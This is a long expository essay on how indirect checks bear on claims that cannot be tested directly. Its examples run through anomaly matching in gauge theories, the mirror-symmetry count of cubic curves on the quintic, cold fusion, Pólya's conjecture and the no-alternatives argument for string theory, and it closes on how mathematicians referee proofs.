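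### Matching anomalies between two descriptions

Anomalies in global symmetries don't have to cancel, but they provide a different check. The strong force binds quarks so tightly that nobody observes them alone, and deriving the resulting particles from the equations is extremely difficult. For theories like this, physicists often guess which massless particles appear at low energies. Gerard 't Hooft found a condition that any such guess has to satisfy. Unless the global symmetry breaks spontaneously, the massless composites must have the same total anomaly as the elementary fermions that form them.

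Csáki and Murayama, in *'t Hooft Anomaly Matching for Discrete Symmetries*, summarise his argument:

1. Add imaginary "spectator" fermions that don't feel the strong force and whose charges cancel the global anomaly of the elementary particles.
2. With the anomaly gone, the global symmetry can be turned into a gauge symmetry, with a force so weak that it hardly affects anything else.
3. This enlarged theory is consistent, so its low-energy description must be consistent too, and its anomalies must also add up to zero.
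4. The strong force doesn't affect the spectators, so they contribute the same amount in both descriptions. The composites must therefore contribute the same amount as the elementary particles did.

Csáki and Murayama extended the condition to *discrete* symmetries, which allow only a fixed number of steps, like the turns that leave a square unchanged. For these symmetries, the two sums usually need to match only up to a multiple of the number of steps. The extended check revealed errors that the original had missed. In the early 1980s, physicists proposed a spectrum for a theory with the gauge group SU(4), and all its continuous anomalies matched. But the theory also has a symmetry with twelve steps, for which one sum is 6 for the elementary particles and 12 for the composites. The difference is 6, which is not a multiple of 12, so the proposal is wrong unless something breaks that symmetry.

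### A match that misled

Matching can also succeed for a wrong guess. *Misleading Anomaly Matchings?* (Brodie, Cho and Intriligator, 1998) shows this for a family of supersymmetric theories with gauge group SO(N). The smallest member of the family with a strong force at low energies has gauge group SO(5). It has ten gauge fields, each with a fermion partner, and one matter field S, a symmetric 5 × 5 matrix whose diagonal entries add up to zero. Such a matrix has 14 independent entries, so S adds 14 more fermions.

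The theory has a global symmetry called R-symmetry, under which the partners of the gauge fields have charge 1 and the fermions in S have charge −3/7. The natural guess is that at low energies the strong force confines all of these particles, leaving only four massless composites, made from two, three, four and five copies of S. Their fermions have charges 1/7, 5/7, 9/7 and 13/7.

| Description | Sum of charges | Sum of cubes |
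|---|---|---|
| Elementary fermions | 10 − 14 × 3/7 = 4 | 10 − 14 × 27/343 = 3052/343 |
| Proposed composites | (1 + 5 + 9 + 13)/7 = 4 | (1 + 125 + 729 + 2197)/343 = 3052/343 |

A fraction like 3052/343 is unlikely to come out the same in both descriptions by accident. The theory also has a discrete symmetry with 14 steps, and its main anomaly is 14 in both. Brodie and colleagues show that these matches hold for every N in the family.

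They then give several reasons why the proposed spectrum must still be wrong. The most decisive concerns the case where S has a very large mass. S then drops out at low energies, leaving only the gauge fields and their partners. Physicists already knew that this simpler theory has N − 2 lowest-energy states that preserve supersymmetry, or three for SO(5). Under the proposed description there would be none, because adding the mass would break supersymmetry.

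Another problem appears when S is not zero. If two of the matrix's five eigenvalues are equal, part of the gauge symmetry survives, along with a massless particle like the photon. This remains true as S approaches zero, where the proposal allows only the four composites. Brodie and colleagues conclude that the particles probably go on interacting at low energies instead of forming free composites. They consider the anomaly match a coincidence, though one with a mathematical explanation.

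The explanation comes from a related family of theories with gauge group Sp(2N), where the matter field is antisymmetric instead of symmetric. In those theories the composites do form, so the anomalies have to match. Because of a formal relation between the two kinds of group, replacing 2N with −N turns the anomaly formulas for Sp(2N) into those for SO(N). For example, the sum of the R-charges in the Sp(2N) theory is −2N − 1, which becomes N − 1, or 4 for SO(5). The same replacement works in the formula for the cubes. The two agreements in the table therefore appear to have a common mathematical cause, and the second adds much less evidence than it seems to.

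Checking discrete anomalies gave some warning that the SO(N) guess was wrong, but not in every case. Physicists consider some of the discrete anomaly conditions less binding than the main one, because unknown heavy particles can change whether they hold. Csáki and Murayama call the failure of these weaker conditions the first sign that the guess was wrong. For SO(6), one of the sums is 20 for the elementary particles and 440 for the composites, and the difference of 420 is not a multiple of 16, as it should be. For SO(5), the sums are 14 and 224, which differ by 15 × 14, so the condition is satisfied. The other weaker conditions also hold for SO(5).

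The main discrete check, which the wrong guess for SO(5) passes, also seems to produce false alarms. The accepted description of the Sp(6) theory appears to fail it. The check gives 14 for the elementary particles and 5 for the composites, and these should differ by an even number. Brodie and colleagues suggest that the theory breaks part of the discrete symmetry, in which case the difference would not have to be even.

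### When physicists disagree about the check

In the examples so far, physicists agreed on what the anomalies were, but they disagree about them for certain *chiral* gauge theories, in which the gauge force acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles. Computer simulations have greatly helped physicists study the strong force, but a mathematical theorem rules out the usual way of simulating chiral theories, so anomalies are one of the few reliable guides to how these theories behave.

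One much-studied theory has gauge group SU(N), a fermion described by a symmetric matrix, and N + 4 fermions of a simpler type. It may confine its particles, preserve all its global symmetries and leave a single kind of massless composite fermion. Or it may be in a *Higgs phase*, in which pairs of fermions condense throughout space and break some of the symmetries. Both possibilities pass the usual 't Hooft test.

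Stefano Bolognesi, Kenichi Konishi and Andrea Luzio argued in *Dynamics from symmetries in chiral SU(N) gauge theories* (2020) that a subtler anomaly rules out the confining phase when N is even. They combined a type of symmetry that acts on closed loops instead of particles with the operation that reverses the sign of every fermion field. They found that, in certain background fields, this operation multiplies the partition function, the theory's central quantity, by −1. The massless composite does not reproduce that sign, so it could not be the right low-energy description.

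A year later, Boyle Smith, Karasik and colleagues (2021), in *On Discrete Anomalies in Chiral Gauge Theories*, replied that there is no such anomaly. The sign depends on whether the whole number that measures the background field's strength is odd or even. They traced the claim to an error of a factor of two in the allowed strengths. With the correct factor, they argued, the number is always a multiple of four in the setting of the original argument, so the sign never changes. They supported this with a separate mathematical classification of the possible anomalies. They also constructed explicit paths from other theories to the disputed massless fermion, to show that the symmetries don't forbid it. They remark that their paper mainly increases ignorance, and they don't claim that the theory ends up in the phase with the massless fermion.

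Both papers appeared in the *Journal of High Energy Physics*, so peer review did not settle the disagreement. Bolognesi, Konishi and Luzio (2023) reply in *The Z_2 anomaly in some chiral gauge theories*. They accept that their original argument was flawed because it used a background field that becomes singular at some point, but they object that the fields their critics allow correspond to a transformation that leaves the fermions unchanged. To avoid the singularity, they add a pair of fermions and another field, giving an enlarged theory that reduces to the original at low energies. They find the same anomaly in the enlarged theory, and a further mismatch that also applies to odd N. Their argument relies on the stated assumption that thin tubes called vortices in the added field contribute nothing to the matching at low energies.

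Bolognesi, Konishi and colleagues have since extended the method to several related theories. In *Chiral gauge theories, generalized anomalies and breaking of the color-flavor-locked center symmetry* (2024), they conclude that the newer anomalies strongly favour Higgs phases in these theories. Anber (2025), in *Anomalies on ALE spaces and phases of gauge theory*, applies a different test, using a curved space that extends to infinity instead of the closed spaces that physicists normally use. In one SU(5) theory, the proposed composites match all the anomalies in the standard classification for closed spaces but fail to match those on this space. The result depends on there being no new physics at the distant boundary. Anber considers this assumption reasonable, but a critic could reject it instead of the composites.

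The objection to the 2020 argument looks sound so far, since the argument's proponents have replaced the disputed step. Whether the replacement works depends on what happens to the vortices, which the 2023 paper leaves for later work. If the replacement fails, the subtler anomaly was a false alarm for the same reason as Einstein's: both came from imposing a condition that a correct theory doesn't have to satisfy.

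Calculating what the theory does would be more convincing than another anomaly argument. *Confinement without symmetry breaking in chiral gauge theories* (2026) attempts this for the same class of theories, using approximate equations for how the forces change from high to low energies. It finds support for a phase that confines without breaking the symmetries, which the 2020 paper had excluded for even N. The calculation does not yet determine which massless particles the phase contains, and the paper allows for alternatives to the single composite.

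## When does a side prediction support a claim that cannot be tested directly?

Strings, if they exist, are probably far too small for any accelerator to detect. String theorists have therefore looked for consequences of their theory that can be checked without an accelerator. In 1991 they found a consequence in pure mathematics that at first seemed wrong.

### Counting curves with string theory

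Six of string theory's ten dimensions have to be curled up too small to notice. They can take the shape of a *Calabi–Yau manifold*, the simplest of which is the *quintic threefold*, the set of solutions of a fifth-degree equation. Mathematicians wanted to know how many *rational curves* of each degree lie on it. A rational curve of degree d is traced out by polynomials of degree d, so degree 1 gives straight lines, degree 2 gives conics such as circles, and degree 3 gives cubics. Hermann Schubert found 2,875 lines in the nineteenth century and Sheldon Katz found 609,250 conics in the 1980s, but the number of cubics was still unknown.

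Candelas, de la Ossa and colleagues (1991), in *A Pair of Calabi-Yau Manifolds as an Exactly Soluble Superconformal Theory*, obtained one by an indirect route:

1. Physicists had conjectured that Calabi–Yau manifolds come in pairs that look different but give the same physics, which they called *mirror symmetry*. The quintic has one parameter for its size and 101 for its shape, and its mirror has 101 for size and one for shape.
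2. A quantity called the Yukawa coupling, which measures how strongly certain particles interact, must be the same for both. It is hard to calculate on the quintic, because strings can wrap around the rational curves and every curve adds a correction.
3. On the mirror, the coupling has no such corrections, so Candelas and colleagues could calculate it exactly.
4. They translated the answer back to the quintic, wrote it as a series, and read off the number of curves from the coefficients.

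The series begins 5 + 2,875q + 4,876,875q² + 8,564,575,000q³, where q depends on the size of the quintic. The coefficient of q is the number of lines. Each conic adds 2³ = 8 to the coefficient of q², and each line adds 1, because a string can wrap around a line twice. The number of conics is therefore (4,876,875 − 2,875)/8 = 609,250, which agrees with Katz. Each cubic adds 3³ = 27 to the coefficient of q³, and each line again adds 1, so the number of cubics is (8,564,575,000 − 2,875)/27 = 317,206,375.

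Two Norwegian mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, were counting the cubic curves on the quintic by a method that other mathematicians trusted. Putting the formulas for a cubic curve into the quintic equation gives a polynomial of degree 15, and all 16 of its coefficients must be zero for the curve to lie on the quintic. Cubic curves in the surrounding space have 16 adjustable parameters, so there are as many conditions as unknowns and the number of solutions should be finite. *Rational Curves on Calabi-Yau Threefolds* explains how Ellingsrud and Strømme turned this into a calculation in algebraic geometry that required computers.

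At a meeting in Berkeley in 1991, Ellingsrud and Strømme announced 2,682,549,425, more than eight times the physicists' number. According to the physicist Brian Greene, quoted in Manin's *Forgotten Motives* (2014), the participants argued for days. About a month later they received an email with the subject "Physics Wins!". Ellingsrud and Strømme had found an error in their code, and the corrected program gave the physicists' number, 317,206,375. Candelas, however, told the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute (SMRI, 2024) that the dispute took a year to resolve and that the error was elementary. In the meantime, he said, algebraic geometers had sided with the Norwegians because the geometers understood their method in principle.

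The mismatch was therefore a false alarm, and simple arithmetic might have suggested where the mistake was. The two counts that everyone accepted, 2,875 and 609,250, are both multiples of 125. So are 317,206,375 and the other seven numbers in the physicists' table, which goes up to degree 10, but 2,682,549,425 is not. Two accepted cases are weak evidence for a pattern, but they would have been a reason to reread the program first.

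### Why the number is hard to hit by luck

A wrong formula that gave whole numbers of about the right size could have given any of hundreds of millions of other values, so the match is unlikely to be luck. An exact match can also mislead because of a hidden mathematical cause, as the anomaly match for SO(N) theories did. Such a cause is less likely for the cubics, because the physicists did their calculation on a different manifold, so the two methods had very little in common.

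Ellingsrud and Strømme knew the physicists' answer when they found their error, and people who know the expected answer tend to stop looking for mistakes once they reach it. But fixing an elementary bug is very unlikely to make a program output a particular nine-digit number by chance. They later got the same number by a different method in *Bott's formula and enumerative geometry*. In *Rational curves on Calabi-Yau manifolds*, Katz checked further predictions of mirror symmetry for low-degree curves on higher-dimensional manifolds and found that they were all correct.

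Candelas and colleagues already had another kind of evidence in the whole numbers their calculation produced. They had assumed, without deriving it, the rule that a line adds 1 for a string that wraps around it twice, and they cited the whole numbers as evidence that the assumption was correct. Had each line added the full 8, the number of conics would have been 606,734.375. With their rule, every count up to degree 10 is a whole number, which requires the coefficients to satisfy a divisibility condition at each degree (by 2³ for conics, by 3³ for cubics, and so on). Random whole-number coefficients would meet all nine conditions about once in 5 × 10¹⁹ tries. Candelas and colleagues considered the whole numbers more compelling than the agreement with the known numbers of lines and conics.

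All of this persuaded people who could not follow the derivation. Morrison, in *Mirror symmetry and rational curves on quintic threefolds*, described the physicists' calculation as "generally quite difficult to follow for mathematicians" and rewrote it in mathematical language. Mathematicians could check a predicted number long before they could judge the argument behind it. Later in the 1990s, they proved the physicists' formula for every degree.

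### Does the match support string theory?

The quintic would contain 317,206,375 cubics whether or not strings exist. The match is therefore strong evidence for the mathematics of mirror symmetry, but much less clearly evidence about nature.

String theory starts from physical principles and leads to surprising, correct results in mathematics. Rickles (2010) argues in *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory* that this gives some reason to believe the theory. His argument resembles a well-known one in the philosophy of science, that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they weren't at least roughly true.

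Rickles also discusses an objection from the physicist Lee Smolin. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin proposed that atoms were knots in the ether. His idea led Peter Guthrie Tait to classify knots, which began a successful branch of mathematics. However, atoms are not knots. Rickles replies that mathematical success counts for less than a good experiment, and that Kelvin's idea had some merit because knots now appear in several parts of physics. He also accepts that knot theory should have counted in favour of Kelvin's atoms until better evidence appeared. Here he seems to concede most of the objection, because a false theory of atoms passed the check, which would have misled anyone who relied on it.

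The discoverers differ a little. Candelas told SMRI that he doesn't think a theory this rich could fail to apply to the physical world in some way, while de la Ossa allowed that string theory may not be the final theory.

String theory's match with black hole entropy is an example from physics. In the 1970s, Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking argued that a black hole has an entropy equal to a quarter of its horizon area, in natural units. Entropy usually measures the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside, but nobody knew what these arrangements were for a black hole. In 1996, Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa counted them for a special kind of five-dimensional black hole with three charges, in *Microscopic Origin of the Bekenstein-Hawking Entropy*. They did the count with gravity so weak that no black hole forms, and relied on supersymmetry to keep the number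 the same as gravity becomes stronger. *Conceptual Aspects of Gauge/Gravity Duality* (2015) describes how the result matched the entropy already known for that black hole.

The string theory calculation had no adjustable number that could have produced the factor of one quarter in the entropy formula. Loop quantum gravity, a rival theory, also gives an entropy proportional to the area, but its theorists originally had to choose the value of a free parameter to get the quarter. According to *Conceptual Analysis of Black Hole Entropy in String Theory* (2019), most string theorists believe that Strominger and Vafa explained where the formula comes from. However, nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole, and astronomers have never seen the kind of black hole used in the calculation. The match shows that string theory agrees with an earlier theoretical argument, which any correct theory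 of quantum gravity would probably have to do.

### Cold fusion and the missing neutrons

On March 23, 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a glass cell at room temperature. They had used a palladium electrode to pass a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen. They reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

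Outsiders had difficulty checking the heat measurements, but fusion has another consequence that is much easier to detect. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they do so in one of two ways, about equally often. They can form helium-3 and a neutron, which releases 3.27 million electronvolts (MeV), or tritium and a proton, which releases 4.03 MeV. The average is 3.65 MeV, or about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. One watt is one joule per second, so it requires

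1/(5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² fusions per second.

Half of these reactions release a neutron, which makes about 9 × 10¹¹ neutrons per second for every watt of heat. Anyone who stood near the cell would have received a lethal dose within hours. Fleischmann and Pons claimed to have produced watts of heat, yet they remained in good health. They reported some neutrons, but millions of times too few, and physicists at MIT soon showed that the gamma rays cited as evidence of those neutrons did not match the gamma rays that neutrons would produce.

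A failed side prediction refutes a claim only if the prediction follows from the claim. When nobody found the neutrons expected from fusion, defenders of cold fusion replied that deuterium might fuse differently inside palladium, forming helium-4 and passing all the energy to the metal as heat. Deuterium fusion normally forms helium-4 only about once in ten million reactions, and it then emits a very energetic gamma ray, which nobody detected. The missing neutrons ruled out ordinary fusion, and anyone who still believed that fusion produced the heat had to reject well-established nuclear physics.

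The revised claim has its own side prediction, which is that each watt of fusion power should produce about 2.6 × 10¹¹ atoms of helium-4 per second, at 23.8 MeV per fusion. This is much harder to test, because air contains helium and can leak into the apparatus. Reviews for the US Department of Energy in 1989 and 2004 did not find the evidence for fusion convincing.

### A conjecture that held for 906 million cases

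In 1919 the mathematician George Pólya conjectured that, for any whole number n from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, an odd number, and 10 = 2 × 5 has two, an even number. The conjecture only just holds for n = 10, where exactly half of the numbers (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8) have an odd number of prime factors. The number 1 counts as even because it has zero prime factors.

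It keeps holding for more than 906 million values of n. But Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that it fails somewhere, and Minoru Tanaka showed in 1980 that the first failure is at n = 906,150,257.

The 906 million passes are much weaker evidence than they appear to be, because they were not separate tests. Moving from n to n + 1 changes the lead of numbers with an odd number of prime factors over those with an even number by exactly 1. If that lead is 500, the conjecture cannot fail for the next 500 values of n, however those values factor.

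The lead also changes slowly on a larger scale. It is typically about 0.7 times the square root of n, but a sum of waves can make it larger or smaller. The waves depend on the logarithm of n, so each one goes through about as many cycles between 1,000 and 2,000 as between 1 million and 2 million. The conjecture fails only when enough of them combine to make the lead negative. Since reaching 906 million from 1 takes about thirty doublings, checking every number up to 906 million is more like running a few dozen tests than 906 million.

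Mathematicians had theoretical reasons to doubt the conjecture long before anyone found a counterexample. In 1942 Albert Ingham showed that it would require exact relations among the frequencies of these waves, which nobody had a reason to expect. His argument was better evidence about the conjecture than checking the next hundred million cases would have been.

### What makes a prediction telling

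Pólya later wrote *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), about how mathematicians judge conjectures they cannot yet prove. A conjecture becomes more credible when one of its consequences turns out to be true. He thought its credibility increases most when the consequence would be very unlikely if the conjecture were false, and when the consequence differs from those already checked. The cubics meet both conditions, while checking one more value of n in Pólya's own conjecture meets neither.

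The philosopher Deborah Mayo turns a similar idea into a requirement for evidence. In her account, a claim passes a *severe test* if the result fits the claim and the test would very probably have given a result that fit less well if the claim were false. The excess heat in Utah fit the claim of fusion, but measuring it was not a severe test because mistakes in measuring heat are common and could have produced the same result. The claim would have passed a severe test if the experiment had found 10¹² neutrons per second, because mistakes in measuring heat don't produce neutrons.

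How severe a test is depends on which claim it tests. The count of cubics severely tested mirror symmetry, because it would almost certainly have come out wrong if mirror symmetry were false. But it would still have come out right if string theory were a false theory of nature with sound mathematics, so it did not severely test string theory as a theory of nature. For this reason, Mayo recommends testing large theories piece by piece, and a severe test of one piece isn't automatically a severe test of the rest.

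Many scientists also give more credit for predicting a fact than for *accommodation*, which means fitting a theory to a fact already known. For example, Candelas and colleagues knew the number of conics in advance and had assumed, without deriving it, how much a doubly wrapped line contributes. Someone could have chosen that contribution to match the known number. Nobody knew the number of cubics, so predicting it with the same rule was a harder test.

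Whether the theorist already knew the result matters less than how much freedom they had to adjust the theory to fit it. In 1915, Einstein used general relativity to calculate how much more Mercury's orbit shifts than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known about this extra shift for decades, but the match was still strong evidence because general relativity had no free number that he could adjust to get it. Green and Schwarz had no such freedom in their anomaly calculation either. But an outsider often can't tell how many versions a theorist tried and discarded before publishing, and a prediction made before the result is known removes that doubt.

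### The no-alternatives argument

Philosophers have also asked whether scientists can have good grounds for trusting string theory when it has no experimental support. In *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015), Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger argue that a long, unsuccessful search for a rival is evidence for a theory. They don't claim that it proves the theory. By a theory being right, they mean that it fits all the relevant observations, including future ones. Their argument has five main premises:

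1. Some unknown number of other theories could solve the same problem. The number may be zero, and we should not be certain that it is infinite.
2. The more alternatives there are, the less likely it is that the theory we have is the right one.
3. The more alternatives there are, the less likely scientists are to have found none. They are also more likely to find none if the problem is harder.
4. The difficulty of the problem doesn't depend on how many alternatives exist.
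5. The failure to find an alternative affects the theory's chances only through what it tells us about the number of alternatives.

If scientists search hard for alternatives to a theory and find none, then by premise 3 it is more likely that few exist. By premise 2, the theory is then more likely to be right. The proof also assumes that the effects in premises 2 and 3 are not zero.

The size of the effect depends partly on how often scientists miss alternatives that exist. Imagine 100 theories like this one, of which 50 have no alternatives and 50 have ten each. Suppose 90% of the theories without alternatives are right, but only 10% of the others, so 50 of the 100 are right overall. If scientists miss all ten alternatives half the time, they will find no alternative to 75 of the theories: all 50 that have none, and 25 of the rest. About 47.5 of those 75 are right, so the failed search raises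 the chance that a theory is right from 50% to 63%. If the problem is so hard that scientists miss all ten alternatives in 48 cases out of 50, the chance rises only to 51%.

Quantum gravity is an extremely hard problem, so the second calculation may be closer to the truth. Dawid therefore combines the argument with two others, which *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) summarizes. According to the argument from *unexpected explanation*, a theory is more likely to be true if it turns out to explain something it was not designed to explain. String theorists often cite black hole entropy as an example. According to the *meta-inductive* argument, a theory is more likely to be true if experiments later confirmed other theories in the same field that scientists had trusted on similar grounds. The usual example is the Higgs boson, which physicists expected for decades before detecting it in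 2012. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) explains that Dawid wants at least two of the three arguments to hold, and preferably all three.

In *Defend the Integrity of Physics* (*Nature*, 2014), George Ellis and Joseph Silk objected that physicists cannot know there are no alternatives, because they may not have found them yet. They also wanted supporters of any theory to say what observation would make them give it up, and did not regard a theory as scientific if nothing would. Dawid can accept the first point, since his argument requires only that the failure to find alternatives be informative. He also doesn't propose to replace experiments, and agrees that only they could settle whether string theory is right.

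Carlo Rovelli, one of the founders of loop quantum gravity, makes a more specific objection in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016). He points out that alternatives to string theory exist, including his own. He adds that any theory has no alternatives under suitable assumptions, which may be wrong. String theorists can answer that loop quantum gravity doesn't try to unify all the forces, so it is not an alternative solution to the same problem. But this answer depends on the kind of assumption Rovelli was worried about, because nature may not have unified the forces in this way.

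Rovelli also thinks that only experiments can *confirm* a theory in the ordinary sense, because people readily collect other arguments for what they already believe. The dispute is partly about the word, since Dawid uses "confirm" in the technical sense of raising a theory's probability, even slightly. His reply in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) uses this distinction to answer the charge that he treats string theory as established, but it doesn't show that the increase in probability is large.

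To show that, Dawid needs reasonable estimates of how many alternatives there are and how likely scientists are to miss them. According to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, he replied in 2020 that such estimates are plausible in a successful research field. His argument therefore depends mostly on the field's track record. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) calls general relativity and the Standard Model awkward precedents. General relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit from the start, so nobody had to trust it without empirical support.

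Newton's theory of gravity is a contrary precedent, because it had no serious rival for about two centuries and turned out to be wrong. Dawid can reply that it still works extremely well for most of the observations its supporters had in mind, and that he is arguing only for success in the next range of experiments. That reply is reasonable, but it weakens the conclusion for string theory, whose main predictions lie far beyond that range.

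Failing to find alternatives is also informative only if enough people have looked. If physicists become convinced that string theory has no rival, fewer of them will work on one, and the lack of a rival will be weaker evidence that none exists. *No alternative to proliferation* recommends developing rivals deliberately, partly because a theory has much stronger support if it does better than several well-developed competitors. A fair estimate of the track record should also include failed predictions. Many of the physicists who correctly expected the Higgs boson also expected the same accelerator to find supersymmetric particles, but it has found none.

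## How do mathematicians judge a proof without checking every step?

In principle, a mathematical proof is much easier to check than a theory of quantum gravity, because it needs no experiment and everything that matters is in the paper or in earlier work it cites. In practice, referees rarely check every step. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on interviews with 87 journal editors and 8 people who worked for publishers, and on 100 technical referee reports. The interviewees said refereeing a paper takes them eight to ten hours on average, although one said fifty hours was not unusual. Because refereeing is so slow, editors usually ask only one referee to check a paper. In a smaller survey Greiffenhagen cites, only half of 13 editors expected the referee to check all the details.

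### How referees choose what to read

Referees usually start with the outline of the argument, then look for the places where it is most likely to fail. Experts often know where these are because they have tried to solve the problem themselves. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, because "this is where the action has to be". Another read the first part of a 34-page paper very carefully, found it excellent, and simply believed the second part because it was plausible.

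Referees become suspicious when a lemma (a minor result used to prove the main one) doesn't fit what they know about the area, when the conclusion is stronger than the methods should allow, or when the level of detail suddenly drops. Line Edslev Andersen, who studies mathematical practice, heard much the same when she interviewed seven mathematicians about refereeing. According to Greiffenhagen, the mathematicians compared a paper's results with what they already knew, and typically checked in detail only those that looked surprising or suspicious.

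It is sensible for a referee with ten hours to check the steps that look doubtful, but this misses errors in steps that look plausible. A referee with the same training as the author will probably find the same steps plausible. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

Referees rarely find a mistake that destroys the result. Much more often, they find a *gap*, a place where they can't see how one line follows from the previous one. Authors leave out routine steps on purpose, since a proof with every detail would be unreadable, so a gap may or may not hide a problem. The author can usually fill it, but sometimes can't, as when a referee's question exposed a fundamental flaw in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Some gaps are false alarms. One referee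 wrote in a second report that he or she was no longer sure why the proof had seemed wrong the first time. Referees can also fail to find a mistake in a paper they don't believe. One interviewee and a colleague had spent several weeks on such a paper.

A referee who notices a problem also has to recognise how serious it is. Washington University in St. Louis (2026) describes a possibly hypothetical paper in which a key lemma required a condition that contradicted the theorem's assumptions. The referee noticed the inconsistency but listed it alongside notation problems and recommended minor revisions.

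### Do mathematicians skim a proof first?

Most of this evidence consists of mathematicians' descriptions of their own habits, which may not be accurate. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine mathematicians at an American research university and compared their answers with earlier interviews with eight others. They concluded that mathematicians "zoom in" on single steps, but also "zoom out" to judge whether the main methods could produce the theorem. One of the nine said that he doesn't always check each step, even as a referee. If the main idea works, he thinks the details probably will too.

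The same two researchers then surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading American departments and published the results under the same title, *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2014). Of those who responded, 92% agreed that they commonly skim a proof in a respected journal for its main ideas before reading it line by line.

*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) used eye tracking to test whether mathematicians skim a proof before reading it closely. Twelve mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates judged six short arguments on a screen. If the mathematicians had skimmed first, they should have reached the last line early, but on average they first looked at it after half of their total reading time had passed. They moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often than the students, mostly between neighbouring lines, which suggests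 that they were working out how each line followed from the one before. One mathematician said afterwards that she typically scans a proof before reading it closely, but her eye movements didn't show this.

Weber and Mejia-Ramos reanalysed the recordings and concluded that the mathematicians had often skimmed after all. Inglis and Alcock replied in *Skimming* (2013) that the reanalysis depended on an invalid assumption. Both sides recognised that the arguments were much shorter than research proofs, so Inglis and Alcock repeated the experiment in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (2018) with ten mathematicians, who each chose a research paper to read, between 4 and 53 pages long. They counted readers as skimming if their attention reached the last third of the paper within the first third of their reading time, and none of the ten did this. If 92% of mathematicians skimmed in this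 sense, the chance of finding none in ten would be about 1 in 100 billion.

The experiment doesn't rule out that referees sometimes start with an overview. The mathematicians could move through the paper only one page at a time, which made jumping to page 37 inconvenient. They were also reading to write a summary rather than to look for errors, but this may not matter much. *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found negligible differences between the two kinds of reading. More importantly, the sessions lasted between 17 and 65 minutes, and Inglis and Alcock acknowledge that what mathematicians call skimming may take that long. This seems plausible for referees, since Greiffenhagen's interviewees typically spend eight to ten hours on a paper.

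The 2012 experiment also showed that mathematicians can disagree about short proofs they have read in full. The twelve mathematicians split evenly over one argument, and five rejected another that earlier researchers had presented as a genuine proof. Some objected to the style, but others wanted to know what the author was taking for granted. Those others may have agreed with their colleagues about each line but disagreed about how much an author may leave out.

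### Trying a proof on examples

All nine mathematicians in the 2011 interviews said they use examples to become more confident in a proof. When one of them is badly confused, he keeps notes in two columns, working through the proof in one and applying the same technique to a special case in the other.

For example, one argument in the 2012 experiment was meant to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. The theorem is true, but one step relied on the false claim that every number that leaves remainder 1 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, because it leaves remainder 1 but its only prime factor, 3, leaves remainder 3. All of the mathematicians rejected the argument, compared with 55% of the undergraduates.

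Someone who had tried 5, 13 and 17 would have found nothing wrong, because those numbers are prime and satisfy the claim automatically. As with limiting cases, the useful examples are those where a false claim would probably fail, which here are numbers with several prime factors, such as 9 or 21. In the earlier interviews, one mathematician who was unsure about a step verified it for a single example and then accepted the whole proof. That is weak evidence unless the example was a hard one, since Pólya's conjecture held for 906 million cases before it failed.

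### Trust in the author

Referees of mathematics papers usually know who wrote them, and many read a proof less carefully if the author has a good record. Greiffenhagen found that referees trust an expert mainly in the expert's own area, and read more carefully when he or she moves into another. Referees also check a paper more thoroughly if its author has a reputation for sloppy work.

In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) showed nine mathematicians six arguments and varied whether each was attributed to a fellow mathematician or an undergraduate. The mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author. This may be rational, since a colleague who leaves out a step probably knows how to fill it in and a student may not. But it means that mathematicians can accept a gap in one paper and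 reject the same gap in another.

Trusting an author's reputation saves time, but it helps least with the errors that are hardest to find. One editor told Greiffenhagen that the difficult cases are papers by very good mathematicians, whose proofs can go wrong in deep and subtle ways. A lack of reputation can also mislead. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire who had published few papers, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Anyone judging by his record would have put the paper aside, but the *Annals of Mathematics* had it checked and accepted it within weeks.

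Mathematicians also trust each other's checks. In the 2014 survey, 72% agreed that they commonly believe a proof is correct because a journal has published it. Mathematicians seem to be more careful when their own work depends on the result. *The Role of Testimony in Mathematics* (Andersen, Andersen and Kragh Sørensen, 2021) reports that many will rely on a theorem without checking its proof only if several experts say they have checked it. Each additional expert makes an undetected error less likely, but less so if they all skipped the same plausible-looking lemma.

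People who use a theorem in their own work often test it in ways that a referee didn't. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that mathematicians typically discover mistakes when they try to apply a result or prove it by another method, and that authors often find their own mistakes. Papers that nobody uses don't get this kind of test, so their age is weak evidence that they are correct.

### Arguments that prove too much

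A reader can sometimes show that a proof is wrong without finding the error, by applying the same argument to a similar statement known to be false. If the argument still seems to work, it *proves too much*, and at least one of its steps must be wrong or incomplete.

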